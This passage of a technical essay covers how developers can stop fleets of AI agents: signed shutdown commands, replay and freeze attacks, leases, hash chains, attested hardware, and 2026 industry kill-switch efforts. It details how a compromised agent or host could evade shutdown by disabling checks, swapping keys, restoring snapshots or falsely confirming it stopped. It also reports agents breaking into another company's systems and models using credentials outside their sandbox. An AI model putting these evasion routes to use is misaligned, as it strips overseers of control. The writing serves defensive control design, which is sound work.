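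The same precaution helps if an attacker breaks the current signature algorithm. The attacker can work out the current secret key, but sees only a hash of the next public key, which can be for a different algorithm.

An agent that never receives the new key will keep obeying the thief. The developer could give every public key an expiry date, but an agent whose key has expired can no longer verify genuine shutdown orders either.

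## When the agent or its host is compromised

A signature lets an agent check that a command is genuine. The agent will stop only if the command reaches it, its program runs the check as the developer wrote it, and the program then carries out the command. No signature scheme can enforce these steps, and an attacker who controls the agent or its host can prevent all of them.

### The honest verifier

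In the games that define security for an MDVS, the attacker wins by getting an honest verifier to accept a forgery, or by getting two honest verifiers to disagree. An honest verifier runs Verify on whatever it receives and acts on the result. Making an agent ignore a genuine command does not count as a win. If malware changes one line of an agent's program so that it runs Verify but keeps running whatever the output, the scheme still meets every security definition, because none of them covers that agent.

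The papers on remote-controlled devices state the same assumption explicitly. Minematsu and colleagues assume that every device receives commands without errors. They exclude attacks that block commands or use a firmware update to tamper with the software that checks them. Watanabe and colleagues exclude jamming and point to an existing remedy, spread spectrum, which spreads a radio signal over many frequencies. Spread spectrum helps against jamming, but it doesn't prevent a host from deleting a command after receiving it.

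These exclusions are a problem for schemes meant to stop devices that already run malware. Today's malware writers have little reason to disable a check that hardly any device contains. If manufacturers began using the check to stop infected devices, the next version of the malware would probably disable it.

With agents, the outcome depends on how far the attacker has got. In the running example, 1,000 agents have loaded a malicious plug-in:

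- If the plug-in only feeds bad instructions to the model, the program around the model is intact, and a signed "stop" works.
- If the plug-in runs as code inside the agent's program, it can disable the check. The host can still end the process.
- If the attacker has taken over the host as well, the developer has to cut the agent off from outside.

Suppose the plug-in has disabled the check in 50 of the 1,000 agents. A signed command stops the other 950, but the 50 that the attacker controls most fully keep running. An altered agent can also confirm that it has stopped and carry on, so the developer gets better evidence from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the logs of the tools it was using.

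### Dropped, delayed and replayed commands

Software updates raise a similar problem, since a computer has to fetch signed files over a network that an attacker may control. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page about a design for protecting such updates, lists ten known attacks. Seven of them have close counterparts for shutdown commands:

| Attack on updates | Counterpart for shutdown commands | Defence |
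|---|---|---|
| A malicious server blocks updates | A host or relay drops "stop" | Several delivery routes, and permission to run that expires |
| Indefinite freeze | A host keeps showing the agent an old message that there are no new commands | Signed status messages that expire |
| Rollback | An attacker replays an old "resume" | Sequence number and expiry time |
| Fast-forward | An attacker raises the agent's stored number so far that genuine commands look old | Numbers based on the time of issue |
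| Wrong software | An attacker redirects a genuine "stop" to other agents | Address inside the signed message |
| Endless data | An attacker sends a command that never ends, and the checking program hangs | A length limit |
| Key compromise | A thief signs commands with the developer's key | Separate keys, several signatures, fast replacement |

The freeze is the hardest to notice, because an agent that receives nothing cannot tell whether the developer has sent no order or somebody has blocked it. Under The Update Framework, a client may be unable to update while an attacker answers its requests, but it should recognise that it may be missing something. A developer could make this possible for agents by broadcasting a short signed status message every minute, such as "14:05, latest command is number 58, void after 14:10". An agent that has received only 57 commands can then tell that it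 missed one, and an agent without a valid status message after 14:10 can tell that something is wrong.

An update program in that position can warn its user and keep running the old software, but an agent must either stop or carry on, and if it carries on, the attacker has succeeded.

A hostile host can defeat both the sequence number and the expiry time. Suppose an agent obeyed command 58 and stopped at 14:00, and the host has a saved copy from 13:00. The host restores the copy, sets its clock back to 13:00 and blocks all new messages. The restored agent has no record of command 58, and if the host replays the status messages it recorded between 13:00 and 14:00, the agent will accept them as current.

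The agent could send the developer a random number and accept only a signed reply that includes it, but this does not reliably protect an agent that the host can restore from a saved copy. The copy may include the state of the agent's random number generator, in which case the restored agent would draw the same number as before and the host could replay the old reply. Reliable protection requires something the host cannot reset, such as a hardware counter that only counts up, or a check on a machine the host does not control.

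An attacker who can write to the agent's program can also replace the developer's public key with their own. The agent will then reject every genuine "stop" as a forgery and obey the attacker. Storing a hash of the developer's next public key, as suggested earlier, doesn't help, because the attacker can overwrite the hash too. An honest host could undo the change at the next restart if it always starts its agents from a read-only image and checks the image's hash against a published value. A host under the attacker's control can skip that check.

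Separate keys limit the damage if someone steals one of the developer's own keys. The Update Framework bars online keys, which software uses automatically, from any role that clients ultimately trust. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicles, has a root role that distributes and revokes the public keys of all the other roles. A developer could follow the same pattern with three keys:

- an offline root key, used only to replace the other keys;
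- a key for "stop" commands, held by the on-call engineers;
- an online key for status messages.

Someone who stole the status key could sign messages that conceal command 58, but would also have to block the command itself. They could not issue commands.

### Leases

The Update Framework also holds that trust should expire if nobody renews it. A lease applies this to running agents. It is a short-lived permission to run, and the agent must stop when it runs out:

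1. Before its lease expires, agent 7 asks a lease service for a new one and includes a random number.
2. The service looks for agent 7 on its list of agents to stop.
3. If agent 7 is not on the list, the service signs "agent 7 may run until 14:20" together with the random number.
4. If agent 7 is on the list, or no reply arrives, the old lease runs out and the agent stops.

To stop the 1,000 agents, the developer adds their identifiers to the list. It does not have to send them anything, so there is no address to compress, and no agent learns which others are on the list. An attacker who blocks the agents' messages only ensures that they stop.

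If a million agents each renew a 10-minute lease every 10 minutes, the service handles about 1,667 renewals a second. With the smallest ML-DSA signature on each lease, that is about 4 megabytes of signatures a second, which is easy for a data centre. The slowest agent to stop is one that renewed just before the developer updated the list. It runs for another 10 minutes plus any clock error, or 10 minutes and 30 seconds if its clock is 30 seconds slow.

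A broadcast reaches an agent within seconds, so the developer should also broadcast a signed "stop" and rely on the lease for agents that never receive it. The "stop" should override a lease that is still valid.

Agents should also renew early, or a single lost message will stop a healthy one. If a lease lasts for a time L and agents renew it every R, an agent on the list runs for between L − R and L after the developer's decision. Healthy agents survive any outage of the lease service shorter than L − R. For a million agents, ignoring clock error, this gives:

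| Lease | Renewed every | Renewals per second | Time until a listed agent stops | Outage that stops nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 33,333 | 30 seconds to 1 minute | Under 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,667 | Up to 10 minutes | None |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,333 | 5 to 10 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 556 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Under 30 minutes |
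| 24 hours | 12 hours | 23 | 12 to 24 hours | Under 12 hours |

The main drawback of leases is that a long enough outage stops every agent. If the lease service is down for 10 minutes, all million agents stop, including the 999,000 healthy ones. An attacker who could never forge a "stop" could still stop them all by flooding the service with traffic. A service that is available 99.99% of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year. Agents that renew every 5 minutes can keep running through short interruptions, but a single 53-minute outage would stop the whole fleet. When the service comes back, a million agents will request leases at once, and issuing them at 10,000 a second will take 100 seconds.

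Several independent lease servers make a total outage less likely. But every server needs the current list of which agents to stop, because an agent refused by one server will try the next. An agent doing critical work could have a longer lease, but it would then take longer to stop.

The lease service also needs an online key, and a thief who has it can keep the compromised agents running indefinitely. A hash chain reduces this risk. Every midnight, an offline machine picks a random value for each agent, hashes it 144 times and signs the final result along with the agent's identifier and the date. The agent receives the signed result, and the lease service receives the random value. Every 10 minutes, the service releases the 32-byte value one step further back in the chain, and the agent checks that it hashes to the value it already has. Nobody can work out the next value from those already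 released without reversing the hash function. To stop an agent, the service withholds its next value. A thief who breaks into the service can keep agents running only until midnight.

Leases also stop copies missing from a signed list, because the service will not renew a lease for an identifier the developer doesn't know.

But a lease solves only the problem of blocked messages. An agent with an altered program can ignore the expiry time, and a compromised host can set back the agent's clock. To stop the agent in either case, another party has to check the lease before giving the agent something it needs.

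### Where to put the check

The developer has five main options:

| Who or what checks | What the developer must trust | What the check cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | That nobody has altered the program, its public key or its clock | An agent whose program the attacker controls |
| The host | The operator and the operating system | Agents on a hostile host, and copies on other hosts |
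| The service that issues credentials | The service, and every tool that should reject expired credentials | Credentials that are still valid or came from elsewhere |
| The tools the agent calls | The operator of each tool | Calls to tools that do not check, and jobs already under way |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer, and the program that the hardware vouches for | Agents on other hardware, and attackers who exploit a bug in that program |

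The separate checking program suggested earlier, which runs on the host, is probably the best place to check a signed command, because a plug-in that has taken over only the agent cannot reach it. It fails if the attacker breaks out of the agent's process and takes over the machine, or if the host's operator wants the agent to keep running.

Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that an agent needs to read a customer's files or send a payment. If they expire after 10 minutes and the issuing service refuses to replace them, the agent loses access on the same schedule as with a lease. It can still run and use whatever is on its own host. It might also use the credentials of a healthy neighbouring agent. To prevent that, the service can tie each credential to a key that belongs to one agent, and tools can require a signature with that key on every request. An attacker who has also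 stolen the neighbouring agent's key could still use that agent's credentials.

A tool can act faster because it can check the list of stopped agents on each call. If a bank did this, a stopped agent's next transfer would fail even if the agent had valid credentials. However, the developer doesn't own the bank, and checking the list makes each tool depend on one more outside service. The most useful tool for stopping an agent is often the model itself. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the agent has to contact those servers for each step, and the developer can refuse the request. This doesn't work if the customer's host has its own copy of the model.

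Attested hardware lets the developer find out whether a checking program on someone else's machine is intact. It is the same technology that can turn a deniable order into evidence, but here it protects the developer:

1. The processor loads the checking program into its protected area and computes a hash of it, including the developer's public key.
2. The lease service sends a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
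4. The service issues a lease only if the hash matches that of the genuine program.

An agent with an altered check or a replaced public key gets no lease. The random number keeps the host from replaying an old report. To help enforce the check, the program in the protected area can hold the agent's credentials and make its tool calls, then stop making them when the lease runs out. The rest of the agent, including its plug-ins, stays outside and can only request tool calls.

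The host still controls the power, the network and usually the clock. Cutting the network only makes the lease run out, but to enforce the expiry, the protected program needs a time source that the host can't change, or tools that check the expiry time themselves. The host also stores the program's data and could supply an old copy, so the program should ask the service for the latest command number whenever it starts. The hash describes the program as it was when it loaded, so it would not reveal that an attacker had exploited a bug later. Someone who extracted the processor's signing key could vouch for any program.

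### What companies do in 2026

OpenAI puts its check at the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model in the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
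2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as terminated.

The order never goes to the agent, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is honest. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check every request with Control Room. A cached permission works much like a very short lease. OpenAI wants to make stops immediate.

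If a million agents each needed a new permission every 35 seconds, the system would handle about 28,600 renewals a second. It would handle fewer requests if the servers that run the model downloaded the signed list described earlier and checked it in place of the agents. If 10,000 servers fetched the list every 35 seconds, they would make about 286 requests a second in total.

OpenAI has also accepted the main drawback of leases. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is back. Such an interruption is easier to accept for research than for customers' payroll runs. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company's public services run on a more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

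Refusing output does not stop work already running in the background, such as a script that deletes files. OpenAI therefore also limits what such code can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes sandboxes for models in research, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

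Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. Even a perfect shutdown command would save only 35 seconds of that hour. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

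OpenAI's earlier stops were also less selective. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure, and had later restored limited access. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another AI company's systems, OpenAI paused all research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. A developer with leases could do the same by letting every lease lapse and renewing only those of agents it had checked.

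Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes several other efforts, including the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft. The switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product controls, and in Anthropic's tests some models used credentials or files from outside their sandbox.

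According to Axios, Anthropic's own effort focuses on detecting sabotage and alerting people rather than on automatic shutdown. Of 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring caught only 8 in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. These misses matter for shutdown because no stop mechanism helps with an agent that nobody has noticed.

Neither OpenAI's Control Room nor any of the systems in the Axios article relies on agents to check a signed command. The closest is a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that check for a valid "operating license", a kind of lease, and run only if they have one. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attackers. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also wants kill switches in future AI hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

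A hardware switch would work even if the attacker controlled all the software on the machine, but it cannot stop one agent without stopping the others that share its chip. If the 1,000 malicious agents are scattered at random over 40,000 machines with 25 agents each, they occupy about 988 machines. Switching those off would also stop about 23,700 healthy agents.
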